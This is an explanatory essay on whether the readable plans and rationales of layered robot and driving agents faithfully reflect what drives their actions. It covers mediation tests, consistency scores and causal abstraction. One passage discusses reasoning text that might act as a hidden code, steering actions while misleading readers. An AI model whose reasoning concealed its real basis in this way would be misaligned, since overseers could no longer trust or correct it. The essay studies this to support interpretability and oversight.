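# Faithfulness of high-level explanations for layered AI agents

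## How a layered agent works and what needs explaining

A layered agent is an AI system in which one part chooses goals or plans and another part turns them into actions. Most current examples are robots, and some are self-driving cars. The upper part, the strategic layer, produces plans, subgoals or reasons that people can read, often as a short English sentence. The lower part, the controller, is a neural network that learned its task from examples and outputs motor commands or a driving path. Its workings consist of at least hundreds of millions of unlabeled numbers.

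The design seems to provide its own explanation, since an onlooker can read a command from the strategic layer, such as "open the yellow door", and tell what the robot is doing. *Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent for a simulated grid of locked rooms. Its planner issues commands in English rather than as a vector of numbers, partly so that a human expert can follow them and replace a bad one. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) argues similarly that when physical robots write out their reasoning, people can inspect the text and predict the robots' next steps. The report describes its evidence for this benefit as qualitative.

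An account of an agent's behaviour is faithful if it is true of the process that produced that behaviour. A readable account can still be unfaithful. Whether the strategic layer's account can be faithful depends first on how the layers connect.

### The two layers and the soup task

Both layers are policies, which are rules that give the probability of each available choice in a given situation. The controller chooses among movements, and the strategic layer chooses among subgoals.

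*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical construction, in which engineers train two versions of a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. One version learns to output short commands. The other, called a vision-language-action model, learns from recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control, and outputs movements instead of words. An added network produces these movements in short chunks by refining random noise. Engineers put a planner on top because vision-language-action models are weak at long tasks. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), which compares such designs, attributes this weakness to short training recordings and to training on actions, which often damages the original model's reasoning ability.

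Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the soup in the basket. A can of soup, a can of tomato sauce, a carton of milk and a basket are on the counter. The cameras provide images, and the system may add a text description of them and notes on what has happened so far. The strategic layer takes these inputs and the person's instruction and outputs a subgoal, "pick up the soup". The controller takes the latest images, the robot's joint positions and the subgoal, and outputs a chunk of movement. The arm carries it out, and the controller uses new images to compute the next chunk under the same subgoal. This inner loop runs until a stopping rule ends it. The strategic layer then takes the new images and outputs the next subgoal, "place the soup in the basket".

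The stopping rule can be based on time. Prakash and colleagues give their controller ten steps per subgoal, while Shi and colleagues recompute the command every second, or immediately when the user speaks. The rule can also use a success detector, a model that detects whether the robot has reached the subgoal, as in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. Alternatively, the planner can output an expected duration with each command.

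The choice affects how far the readable text can be relied on at a given moment. If the can slips from the gripper just after the subgoal has changed to "place the soup in the basket", the text describes a plan for a robot that still holds the can, and the subgoal stays in force until the rule fires. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that under periodic updates a subgoal can be as old as a full update interval plus any computing delay.

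### The control loop as a formula

Hu and colleagues write the two layers as a single policy. For subgoals that are sentences, it reads:

$$\pi(a \mid o_{\le t}, I) \;=\; \sum_{l} \pi_C(a \mid o_t, l)\;\pi_S(l \mid m_t, I)$$

The left side is the probability that the whole agent takes action $a$ at time $t$, given the instruction $I$ and all observations $o_{\le t}$ up to then. The right side averages the controller's probability of outputting $a$ over the possible subgoals $l$, weighting each subgoal by the probability that the strategic layer picks it. The strategic layer's probability, $\pi_S(l \mid m_t, I)$, is conditioned on the instruction and a memory $m_t$ that the system compiles from the observations so far. The controller's probability, $\pi_C(a \mid o_t, l)$, is conditioned on the current observation $o_t$ and the subgoal.

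Suppose the strategic layer picks "pick up the soup" with probability 0.9 and "pick up the tomato sauce" with probability 0.1. The soup is on the left, and the controller moves left first with probability 0.95 under the soup command and 0.05 under the sauce command. Before the strategic layer chooses, the probability that the agent moves left first is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Once it chooses, the subgoal stays fixed until the stopping rule fires, and until then only the controller's probabilities for that subgoal matter.

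It pays to look at where each symbol occurs. The instruction $I$ appears only in the strategic layer's term, so the person's words can affect the arm only by way of the subgoal. The scene appears in both terms. The position of the can influences the choice of subgoal, and it also reaches the controller directly through the cameras. Nothing in the formula forces the controller to use the subgoal at all. If $\pi_C(a \mid o_t, l)$ has the same value for every $l$, it comes out of the sum, the strategic layer's probabilities add up to 1, and what remains is

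$$\pi(a \mid o_{\le t}, I) = \pi_C(a \mid o_t).$$

The strategic layer would go on issuing sensible commands, and they would make no difference.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, found something close to this in a planner and controller they had adapted for the test. Their planner passes down waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper state and a duration. When they erased the target position and held the images, the instruction and the controller's random noise fixed, the movement changed by only 0.6% as much as it did when they redrew the noise. The controller did respond to the duration. Unlike the controller in the formula above, this one also receives the person's instruction, so it needed the plan even less.

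The formula derives from the options framework in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option is a course of action that lasts for some time, with three components: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is opening a door. The agent may start when a door is present, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. (An option that times out needs a slightly wider definition, since the current state does not record how long the option has been running.) A higher policy selects an option and, when that option ends, selects another.

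Sutton and colleagues point out that the next action depends on the option already running as well as on the current state. The same camera image of a gripper above a can may lead to different movements, depending on whether the robot is about to pick the can up or has just put it down. An explanation based on the image alone will miss this difference, but a record of the subgoal can supply it.

Layered robots depart from the original framework in two ways. First, each option in the 1999 paper has its own policy, whereas a robot's controller is usually one network that takes the subgoal as an input, so any sentence can serve as an option. Second, the loop of Hu and colleagues has no set of permitted starting states, so the strategic layer can issue "pick up the soup" when there is no soup on the counter, and the controller will still output some movement. Sutton and colleagues saw it as a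 merit of options that researchers could examine the policy inside them. With a learned controller, this is again very hard, even though every option now has a name in English.

### Three arrangements, and what reaches the controller

Researchers use similar words for systems with quite different structures: a separate planner that commands a controller, a single model that writes reasoning and then acts, and a narrator that describes the action afterwards.

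With a separate planner, the controller receives the subgoal as input but usually not the planner's reasons for it. In the system of Shi and colleagues, the controller receives camera images, joint positions and the current command, which replaces the user's request. A controller given the command "pick up one piece of lettuce" therefore has no access to the fact that the user asked for a vegetarian sandwich. The planner's output may also include a spoken reply to the user, which the system removes before passing the command to the controller.

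The planner in *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does much more work, but passes little of it to the controller. When the planner's confidence in its first proposal is low, it generates several candidate subtasks. A second model predicts an image of each candidate's outcome, a third scores the outcomes, and a fourth writes the final subtask with the best candidates as input. The controller receives that subtask, the camera images, the joint state and a short description of the robot's body, but not the rejected candidates or their scores. A rationale that cites those scores could therefore be completely faithful to the choice of subtask and still describe nothing the controller received.

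Some planners pass down more, such as the one in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), which sends a compact command with a fuller description of the action and the nearby scene. Agents can also have more than two layers. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design for humanoid robots in which a vision-language model feeds a vision-language-action model, which in turn feeds a motion controller. The paper's own system drops the learned network in the middle, and the vision-language model instead calls named skills, such as picking up objects and opening drawers.

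A single model that reasons and then acts works differently. It first writes reasoning text, called a chain of thought, and then outputs the movement. For the soup task, it might write "the soup is the can on the left; move the gripper left" and then move the gripper. The text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence what follows. But the model still has the images, the instruction, and the activations (numbers inside the network) from which it produced the text. The action can draw on all of these, so it need not depend on the text.

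In *VLA-OS*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit from implicit planning. In explicit planning, the part of the model that produces actions takes the plan as an input. In implicit planning, the model learns to produce plans during training only because this may improve its actions, and it skips the plan at run time. If an engineer switched the planning part back on to obtain some text, that text could not affect the agent's movement.

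Most experiments on the faithfulness of robot and driving models study single models that reason and then act. Writing text does not by itself make a single model a hierarchy, as Gao and colleagues also note in their survey, but the border is blurred. π0.5, a single model described in the survey, comes close to a planner with a controller because it predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then generates movements conditioned on it, with the subtask changing less often than the movements. Conversely, the planner and controller of Xie and colleagues share much of one network. An example in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* combines a planner with a second model that reasons before acting. A user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, and the planner consults the itinerary and the weather forecast and issues the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The report mentions only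 such instructions being passed to the second model, not the forecast. The second model then writes its own thoughts, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves. Anyone who asks whether "the robot's reasoning" is faithful would have to say whether they mean the planner's text or the second model's.

A narrator is a separate model that sends nothing to the controller. After the soup is in the basket, it receives the video or the log and writes "the robot moved the milk first because it blocked the can". This explanation may be true, but it was written after the arm moved, so it cannot have influenced the movement, and its accuracy depends on the evidence the narrator had.

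Subgoals also don't have to be sentences. The waypoints of Xie and colleagues are positions in space, and other planners draw a path on the camera image. The planner in *Dream What I Can* (2026) generates pictures of future scenes, which are its only link to the controller. People can inspect a path or a picture, though neither shows how hard the gripper should squeeze. Vectors, which are lists of numbers, are harder to inspect. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) have a model reason in vectors that it never turns into text. They argue that a sentence is too coarse for control, because one step of verbal reasoning spans many chunks of movement and has only a weak bearing on the chunk that the robot needs now.

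### Which question the explanation answers

Someone watching the robot can ask why it went for the soup, why it reached for the can the way it did, or why it dropped the can. These questions concern different parts of the system, and an accurate answer to one may be useless for another.

An explanation of why the agent chose a particular subgoal has to come from the strategic layer, including the instruction, the images, and the alternatives it rejected. Cai and colleagues describe an upper layer that determines which subtask is appropriate and a lower layer that determines how to execute it. Skilled execution can't make up for a bad choice of subtask, since "the robot may execute the wrong subtask perfectly".

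A user may ask why the agent carried out a command in a particular way. "Pick up the soup" allows many movements. The arm may come from the left or from above, and the gripper may close near the rim or around the middle. If the planner passes down only the command, the controller chooses among these movements, so a real answer has to come from the controller. If the planner generates the explanation "I approached from the left because the milk was in the way", that explanation is a guess about another network, even if it is plausible.

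*Why did it fail?* A robot's gripper might close without the soup can in it. Gao and colleagues use a similar example, a missed grasp of a cup, to distinguish an outcome from its cause. The estimate of the object's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. In a layered agent, the strategic layer may also have specified the wrong can, or a success detector may have wrongly reported a grasp, so that the next subgoal sends an empty gripper to the basket. "The robot failed to pick up the soup" is compatible with all of these causes, and distinguishing them requires evidence from each component.

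Failures may well be more common in the part of the agent that acts, which produces no text. Gao and colleagues scored planning and acting separately in their VLA-OS models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and found that acting was harder, whichever form the plans took.

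## What it means for a rationale to be faithful

A rationale is text that gives the reasons for an agent's action, whether it appears before, during or after the action. It may convince a reader, help the agent perform better, or accurately describe how the agent arrived at the action. These properties are separate, but people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Plausible, functional and faithful

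Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in explanations of language-processing models. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful to how the model reached its output. One of their examples is a component that learns to generate explanations from ones people have written. Its explanations resemble what a person would write, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did. The same is largely true of a narrator that explains a robot's movements from video.

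The distinction between plausible and faithful reasons matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying reasons and believes that the model used them. In that situation, plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst case.

They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Many researchers still rely on reasoning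 text without checking it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text were unfaithful.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguished whether reasoning text is faithful from whether it is functional, meaning that it improves performance. Engineers mostly train for functional text, by rewarding it only through the action that follows. When Foutter and colleagues compared two training stages of a driving model, the driving often improved without any improvement in the reasoning.

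Each property can occur without the other two. The narrator's text may be plausible and nothing else.

For a case that is only functional, Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, trained three versions of one vision-language-action model. The first writes reasoning text, and the part that produces actions receives it. The second learns to write the same text, but a mask hides the text from the action part. The third never trains on reasoning. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 simulated manipulation cases with altered conditions, the three versions succeeded in 73.5%, 72.9% and 67.6% of cases. In simulated driving they scored 52.3%, 52.5% and 46.4%. So nearly all of the benefit came from learning to write the reasoning, which improved the features that the action part works from. On these tasks the masked version writes no text at all once deployed, so there is nothing for a reader to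 find convincing or true. (The result does not show that the first version ignores its text, only that it could do as well without it.)

Some of the other tasks require memory, such as pressing a button a given number of times. In these tasks, the masked version writes its text while the arm is already moving, and the text goes into a log that the action part receives at later steps. Success on the button task was 7.7% with neither reasoning nor log and 74.3% with both. A log entry cannot affect the movement under way, but it can affect the next one, so a claim that a text had no influence must specify which action it refers to.

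A rationale can also be faithful without being plausible or useful. Suppose the soup is on the left, but the robot writes "the soup is on the right" and reaches to the right because of what it wrote. The text seems absurd to an onlooker who can see the can, and it made the attempt fail, but it is faithful because it correctly explains why the arm went right.

### The mediation definition

To make "true of the process" testable, Foutter and colleagues use the idea of mediation, in which the scene influences the action through the rationale and not around it. They have in mind a single model that reasons and then drives. It writes a description of the scene, $z_1$, then a justification, $z_2$, then a short decision, $z_3$, such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". Finally it outputs an action $a$, which is a series of waypoints for the car. With $o$ for the observation and $K$ for the number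 of steps, the model is "mechanistically faithful" if the following holds for every step $k$ and every replacement $z'$:

$$p(a \mid do(z_k = z'),\, o,\, z_{<k}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K \sim p(\cdot \mid z')}\big[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\big]$$

The left side is the probability of the action after someone overwrites step $k$ with $z'$ and leaves the scene and the earlier steps unchanged. The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks a change made from outside, rather than something the model wrote. The right side is the probability of the action given only the last step, averaged over the remaining steps the model might write starting from $z'$. The scene and the earlier steps don't appear on the right, so they make no further difference once $z'$ is in place.

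In one example, someone changes the decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right". The decision is the last step of the rationale, so for the rationale to be faithful, the waypoints must now bend to the right, and the camera images must not cause the car to stay in its lane.

Foutter and colleagues also give an informal version of the test, which is weaker than the formula. A fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model outputs a lane change with the rationale that the next lane is clear and the line between the lanes is dashed. They argue that if this rationale is faithful, the car should go straight when the tree is removed. But a car whose driving depended only on the images, and not on its own text, would also go straight. Removing the tree changes the images, and the text may change too, so the test can't show whether the text affected the driving. To find out, a tester has to overwrite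 the text and leave the tree in place.

Researchers on language models describe faithfulness the same way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that a prompt influence the answer only through the reasoning, and points out that nobody can establish the causal part of this requirement from transcripts alone.

When an agent has a separate planner and controller, the tester also has to specify which text to overwrite. For example, a planner might reason "the user is vegetarian" and send the controller the subgoal "pick up the lettuce". Overwriting the reason tests whether it determined the subgoal, and overwriting the subgoal tests whether it determines the movement. A rationale for the whole agent is faithful only if both are true.

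### Proposition 1: necessary but not sufficient

Testing a model by overwriting its text is too cumbersome to serve as a training signal, so Foutter and colleagues looked for something that a judge can check on ordinary runs. They chose five pairs: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the waypoints, and the justification and the waypoints. The last pair catches a car that carries out its stated decision in a way that does not fit its stated reason. For each pair, $R$ is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if they are not, and the score of a run is the product:

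$$\mathcal{F} = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

A single inconsistency makes the score 0. By their Proposition 1, the score is 1 on every run if the judge of consistency never errs and the model is mechanistically faithful. This follows because each step in a faithful model comes from the step before it, so neighbouring steps are consistent. Steps further apart are connected only through the steps between them, so the later one still traces back to the earlier one. All five factors are therefore 1.

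Foutter and colleagues stress that a rationale can be consistent with a model's output without being faithful. A model can compute its waypoints directly from the images and write a matching text alongside them. The text and waypoints are then always consistent, but overwriting the text doesn't change the waypoints.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a single model writes either "the soup is on the left" or "the soup is on the right", and then moves the arm. Its text is correct 90% of the time. With probability 0.3 the arm goes where the text directs, and otherwise it goes where the images show the soup to be. Words and movement agree whenever the arm follows the text, and also whenever it follows the scene and the text happens to be right:

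$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.93$$

Now a tester replaces each report with its opposite and keeps the scene and the model's random choices fixed. The arm changes direction only in the 30% of runs where it was following the text. The table compares this agent with one that always follows its text and one that always follows the scene.

| Agent | Words and movement agree | Movement changes when the text is overwritten | Arm goes to the soup |
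|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the text | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows the text with probability 0.3 | 93% | 30% | 97% |
| Always follows the scene | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The values in the agreement column range only from 90% to 100%, although the agents work in very different ways. More accurate reports would make the agents even harder to tell apart by agreement. If the reports were right 99% of the time, even an agent that ignored them would agree with them in 99% of runs. If they were always right, the text-follower and the scene-follower would make identical movements on every ordinary run. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is not true of these two agents.

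The last column shows that the most faithful agent is also the worst at its task, since it inherits every mistake in its text.

A tester must also be careful to count runs in which the movement changed, not runs in which it matches the new text. Counting matches would give the middle agent a score of 37%, because overwriting a wrong report makes it right, and an arm that follows the scene then matches the new text by accident. These accidental matches add 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percentage points, to the score.

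*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies a similar comparison to language models that write an intermediate structure, such as a step-by-step trace of a computer program, before they answer. It measures how often the answer follows from the model's own trace, then changes a value in the trace and measures how often the answer follows from the changed trace. A large drop between the two rates is a sign that the model only appeared to use the trace. For the middle agent in the table, the drop would be 63 percentage points.

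### What the proposition takes for granted

Even the claim that consistency is necessary depends on an assumption. The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that a step which comes from the previous one also fits it, meaning that the model never misperceives or reasons badly. The text-follower in the table violates this assumption. It is as faithful as an agent can be, because the scene affects its movements only through the text. Yet in 10% of runs its report contradicts the scene, so $R(o,z_1)$ is 0 and the run fails the check. Without the assumption, a mismatch between scene and description shows that the text is inaccurate, but doesn't show whether it is faithful.

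The proof also assumes that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. A robot that moved right whenever it wrote "left", and vice versa, would satisfy the mediation formula, because $p(a \mid z_K)$ describes how the model's actions depend on its text, regardless of what the words ordinarily mean. The text would control the arm but mislead readers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, worried about hidden codes of this kind. They trained language models to answer from their reasoning text alone, with the question removed, and then gave the texts to other models. The texts helped even GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not have decoded a sophisticated cipher. A usable definition has to require that, when the text is changed, the action changes as the new words would ordinarily imply.

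The most demanding premise is that each step contains all the relevant information from the steps before it. In the formula, the waypoints depend only on the last step. Suppose that step is "lane keeping". The waypoints have to curve where the road does, but the words "lane keeping" contain no information about the road's shape. A car that derived its waypoints from those words alone could not follow a bend. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes every competent driving model of this kind unfaithful, even one whose text determines every manoeuvre.

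The same difficulty arises for robot arms. *Dream What I Can* considers a robot that has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. The plan "push the T shape from left to right" leaves open where to touch the block, in which direction to push and what positions it should pass through. "Put the green star towards the green circle" does not specify where the star should end up, or what to do if another block is in the way. The system in that paper plans in pictures for this reason, but its controller still receives the current camera images. The strict definition excludes most layered agents because their controllers receive the scene along with the subgoal.

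A model can copy the essentials of a written question into its reasoning if the text is long enough. On five sets of questions tested by Viteri and colleagues, a model that answered from its reasoning alone scored on average three to four percentage points lower than a similar model that could still see the question. It did slightly better on simple arithmetic (98% against 97%) and somewhat worse on school mathematics problems (57.1% against 63.3%). Most of the loss came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, where it scored 55.5% against 68.7%. A model can hardly copy the essentials of a camera image of a cluttered counter in the same way, and a robot has little time to write a longer text. In the robot and driving models that Lu and colleagues trained without a memory log, writing the text already took 53% to 70% of the time needed to produce an action.

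### A weaker, graded definition

It helps to split the strict definition into two conditions, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) does for language models. First, the model must use the reasoning text, so the answer should still depend on the text given the question. Second, the text must be sufficient, so the answer should no longer depend on the question given the text. A model can write a detailed solution that anyone could check but that had no effect on its answer. It can also rely heavily on a text too vague for anyone else to reach the answer from it.

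For an agent in a physical scene, faithfulness should not require sufficiency, only that the agent use the rationale. If the rationale is overwritten while the scene is held fixed, the action must change as the new text implies. The scene may determine details that the text leaves open, but it may not override what the text specifies. If the text reads "turn right", the images may determine how sharply the car turns, but they may not keep it going straight. If it reads "pick up the soup", they may determine where the fingers close, but they may not redirect the arm to the milk. The degree of faithfulness is the share of overwrites that have the implied effect, which is 30% for the middle agent in the table.

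Under this definition, a rationale can omit causes and still be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A common test plants a hint in a question and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the text never mentions it. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed this test were faithful by other measures. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning text. A robot might similarly write "approach from the left" because of a milk carton it does not mention, and then approach from the left because of what it wrote. That text is faithful under this definition, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know about the milk. If the omitted cause were dangerous,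 a high faithfulness score would not reveal it.

A percentage also depends on how the tester scores the similarity between the explanation and the system, which interventions they try and how often, and how they combine the results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, leave these choices to the purpose at hand, since some situations may call for a perfectly faithful account and others not. Jacovi and Goldberg, who doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, suggest asking for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough. For example, the 30% agent may follow its text at random in three runs out of ten, in which case no single rationale deserves much trust. Or it may always follow the text in a recognizable 30% of situations, where its rationales would be reliable. Some robots may be closer to the second case.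 In the vision-language-action models in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), corrupting the reasoning text did most of its damage on tasks where only language determined the goal.

Measuring faithfulness also takes more than one number. *CASE* (2026), which concerns language models, measures both how sensitive the answer is to the reasoning and how much it still depends directly on the instruction once the reasoning is fixed. For the soup robot, the second measurement would mean keeping the text the same and moving the can to the other side, and the middle agent would then change direction 70% of the time. For a language model, less direct dependence counts as more faithful. But a robot arm needs to respond directly to the scene, so direct effects should count against it only when they change choices that the text specifies.

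The faithfulness of a model's reasoning can also change during training. Yu and colleagues trained a small language model to give correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle, and cut its reasoning texts short at successive points to see when it had settled on its answer. As training went on, the reasoning came to matter less to the answer on 19 of the 40 kinds. By the end, cutting the text short made little difference to the answer on 18 kinds.

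### When "faithful" means that the action carries out the plan

Robotics researchers also use the word in another sense. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, call a model's reasoning faithful if its actions reliably bring about the outcomes that the text describes. In their example the model writes that it now needs to pick up the alphabet soup, and the gripper closes on the cream cheese. Their measure is the expected value of

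$$R_{\text{align}}(o_{t:t+H},\, \ell),$$

which scores whether the observations over the next $H$ time steps satisfy the text plan $\ell$. In their tests on familiar tasks the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. Their remedy is to simulate several candidate movements and carry out one whose result fits the plan.

Plan success concerns the outcome, whereas mediation concerns what produced the movement, and an agent can have either without the other. Suppose the robot heads for the soup because its text reads "pick up the soup", and would have headed for the butter if the text had read "butter", but its grip is poor and the can slips. The text is faithful in the mediation sense even though the plan fails. Now suppose the soup is the only object on the counter, and the robot picks up whatever is in front of it. The plan "pick up the soup" succeeds every time,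 although the text has no influence. Success also depends on conditions outside the agent, so a wet can lowers the success rate without changing how the model uses its text.

A mismatch between the plan and the outcome is more clearly called an execution gap, with "faithful" kept for the influence of the text on the robot's actions. Comparing announcements with outcomes can show whether the robot does what it announces, but someone who hopes to correct the robot by editing its text needs to know that the text steers it. If the plan is to pick up the soup and the gripper closes on the cream cheese, the comparison reveals a failure but not whether the robot ignored the word "soup" or aimed for the soup and missed. Replacing "soup" with "butter" in the same scene, and watching whether the arm sets off in a different direction, would help to distinguish these cases.

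## When a high-level description is true of a low-level mechanism

Replacing "soup" with "butter" in a subgoal tests one piece of text at one point in the agent, but an explanation usually claims more. For example, "the hand goes to the object that the subgoal names" describes the whole controller, in terms that appear nowhere in its workings. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a high-level description is true of the low-level mechanism.

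Engineers can inspect every number in the network, but they still need a high-level description to explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that someone could write out a language model completely as one enormous formula, but the formula alone would not explain why the model behaved as it did in a particular case.

### Two models and a mapping

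The theory treats both the controller and the description of it as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the detailed model, the variables are the controller's inputs, activations and outputs, and the rules are its arithmetic. The simple model might have only three variables: the named object, the layout of the counter, and the side the hand moves to. Its one rule is that the hand moves to the side where the named object is. Intervening on either model means fixing a variable at some value, overriding its rule, and letting the rest of the model run.

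An alignment connects the two models by assigning each simple variable a group of detailed variables, with no detailed variable in more than one group. It also specifies which values of the group correspond to each value of the simple variable. For example, thousands of motor commands might all correspond to "left".

The simple model is true of the detailed one if matching interventions have matching effects. A tester can check this by two routes. One is to intervene on the controller, run it, and translate the result into the simple model's terms. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. Both routes must give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues write this as

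$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})) \;=\; \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the detailed model after intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the resulting values of all its variables. The function $\tau$ translates those values, and $\omega$ translates the intervention into one on the simple model $\mathcal{H}$. If the equation holds for every intervention that has a translation, $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$.

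Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment of this kind combines three simplifications: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values of a variable. For the soup robot, an alignment might drop the activations that respond to the lighting, merge the commands to the separate joints into one movement, and merge all movements that end on the left into the value "left". The equation limits these simplifications. Merging the commands "soup" and "butter" into "food" would make the equation fail, because the simple model would predict the same movement for both commands while the controller makes a different movement for each.

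### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, a tester runs a network on one input, called the source, and records some of its activations. The tester then runs the network on another input, called the base, replaces the same activations with the recorded ones, and lets the run continue. The replacement values come from the network's own runs because most arbitrary settings would never occur in normal operation, and nobody could say what they correspond to in the simple model.

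*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the partial sum at a particular location, and then adds the third. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the simple model, the partial sum from the source is 9, and adding the base's third number gives 12. If the network also outputs 12 when it runs on the base input with the source's activations at the supposed location, the hypothesis passes for this pair of inputs. If it still outputs 6, the activations there do not act as the partial sum.

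Researchers often use a weaker method: they train a separate model, called a probe, to read some fact from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

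Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied interchange interventions to two language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences came from a program that applies logical rules in a tree-like order. One model was right 88% of the time and the other 46%. The interventions revealed part of the program's causal structure in the more accurate model and none in the other.

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. When base and source are the same input, the replacement changes nothing, so those pairs only test whether the description predicts ordinary behaviour. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score depends on the simple model's output and not on its variables or rules. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that interchange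 tests cover only internal states that the network produces on some input, so passing them does not guarantee that the description holds for arbitrary states.

### Soup and butter in two layouts

Suppose a controller was trained on recordings in which the soup was always on the left of the counter and the butter always on the right. It has learned to go left for "soup" and right for "butter", regardless of where the objects are. Some real controllers also ignore object positions. The description to test is "the hand goes to the named object".

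In the training layout, the description holds for every possible swap. The two commands give four pairs of base and source, and in all four the hand goes where the description predicts after the swap.

Adding a second layout, in which the two objects have changed places, gives four scenes (two commands in each of two layouts) and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. For each pair, the tester can swap the label, by giving the base scene the source's command, or swap the layout, by arranging the base scene like the source. In one pair, the base is the command "soup" in the exchanged layout, and the source is the command "butter" in the training layout. After a label swap, the command is "butter" and the butter is on the left. The description predicts left, but the controller goes right. After a layout swap, the command is still "soup" and the soup is on the left. The description predicts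 left, and the controller goes left.

The table gives the number of matches for all 16 pairs. The last column tests a rival description, that the hand goes where the named object was in the recordings.

| Layout in base | Layout in source | "Goes to the named object", label swapped | "Goes to the named object", layout swapped | "Goes where the named object used to be", label swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
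| Training | Training | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Training | Exchanged | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Exchanged | Training | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Exchanged | Exchanged | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The rival description also matches the controller on every layout swap, because the layout affects neither. So this controller has a true high-level description that is as short and readable as the false one, but different from the one the label suggests. In this controller, the word "soup" is in effect the name of a place. If someone puts a jar of jam on the left and gives the command "pick up the soup", the hand will go to the jam.

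A controller that moves left or right at random would also be expected to score 8 out of 16. The total score therefore can't distinguish a controller that has learned a definite but different rule from one that has learned none, though the rows of the table can.

The label and the layout are both inputs, so each swap in this example is the same as running the controller on another ordinary scene, and anyone could find the fault by moving the can. Copying activations becomes necessary when a description concerns something inside the controller. For example, two controllers might reach the soup in both layouts, one by locating the named object and the other by taking the object's old side from memory and reversing it whenever the counter looks rearranged. They behave identically in all four scenes, so only an intervention on their internal values could show which description is true of which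 controller.

### Why a simpler explanation can be better

Several philosophers have argued that a simple model can be a better explanation than a detailed model that leaves nothing out, even for people who can follow the details.

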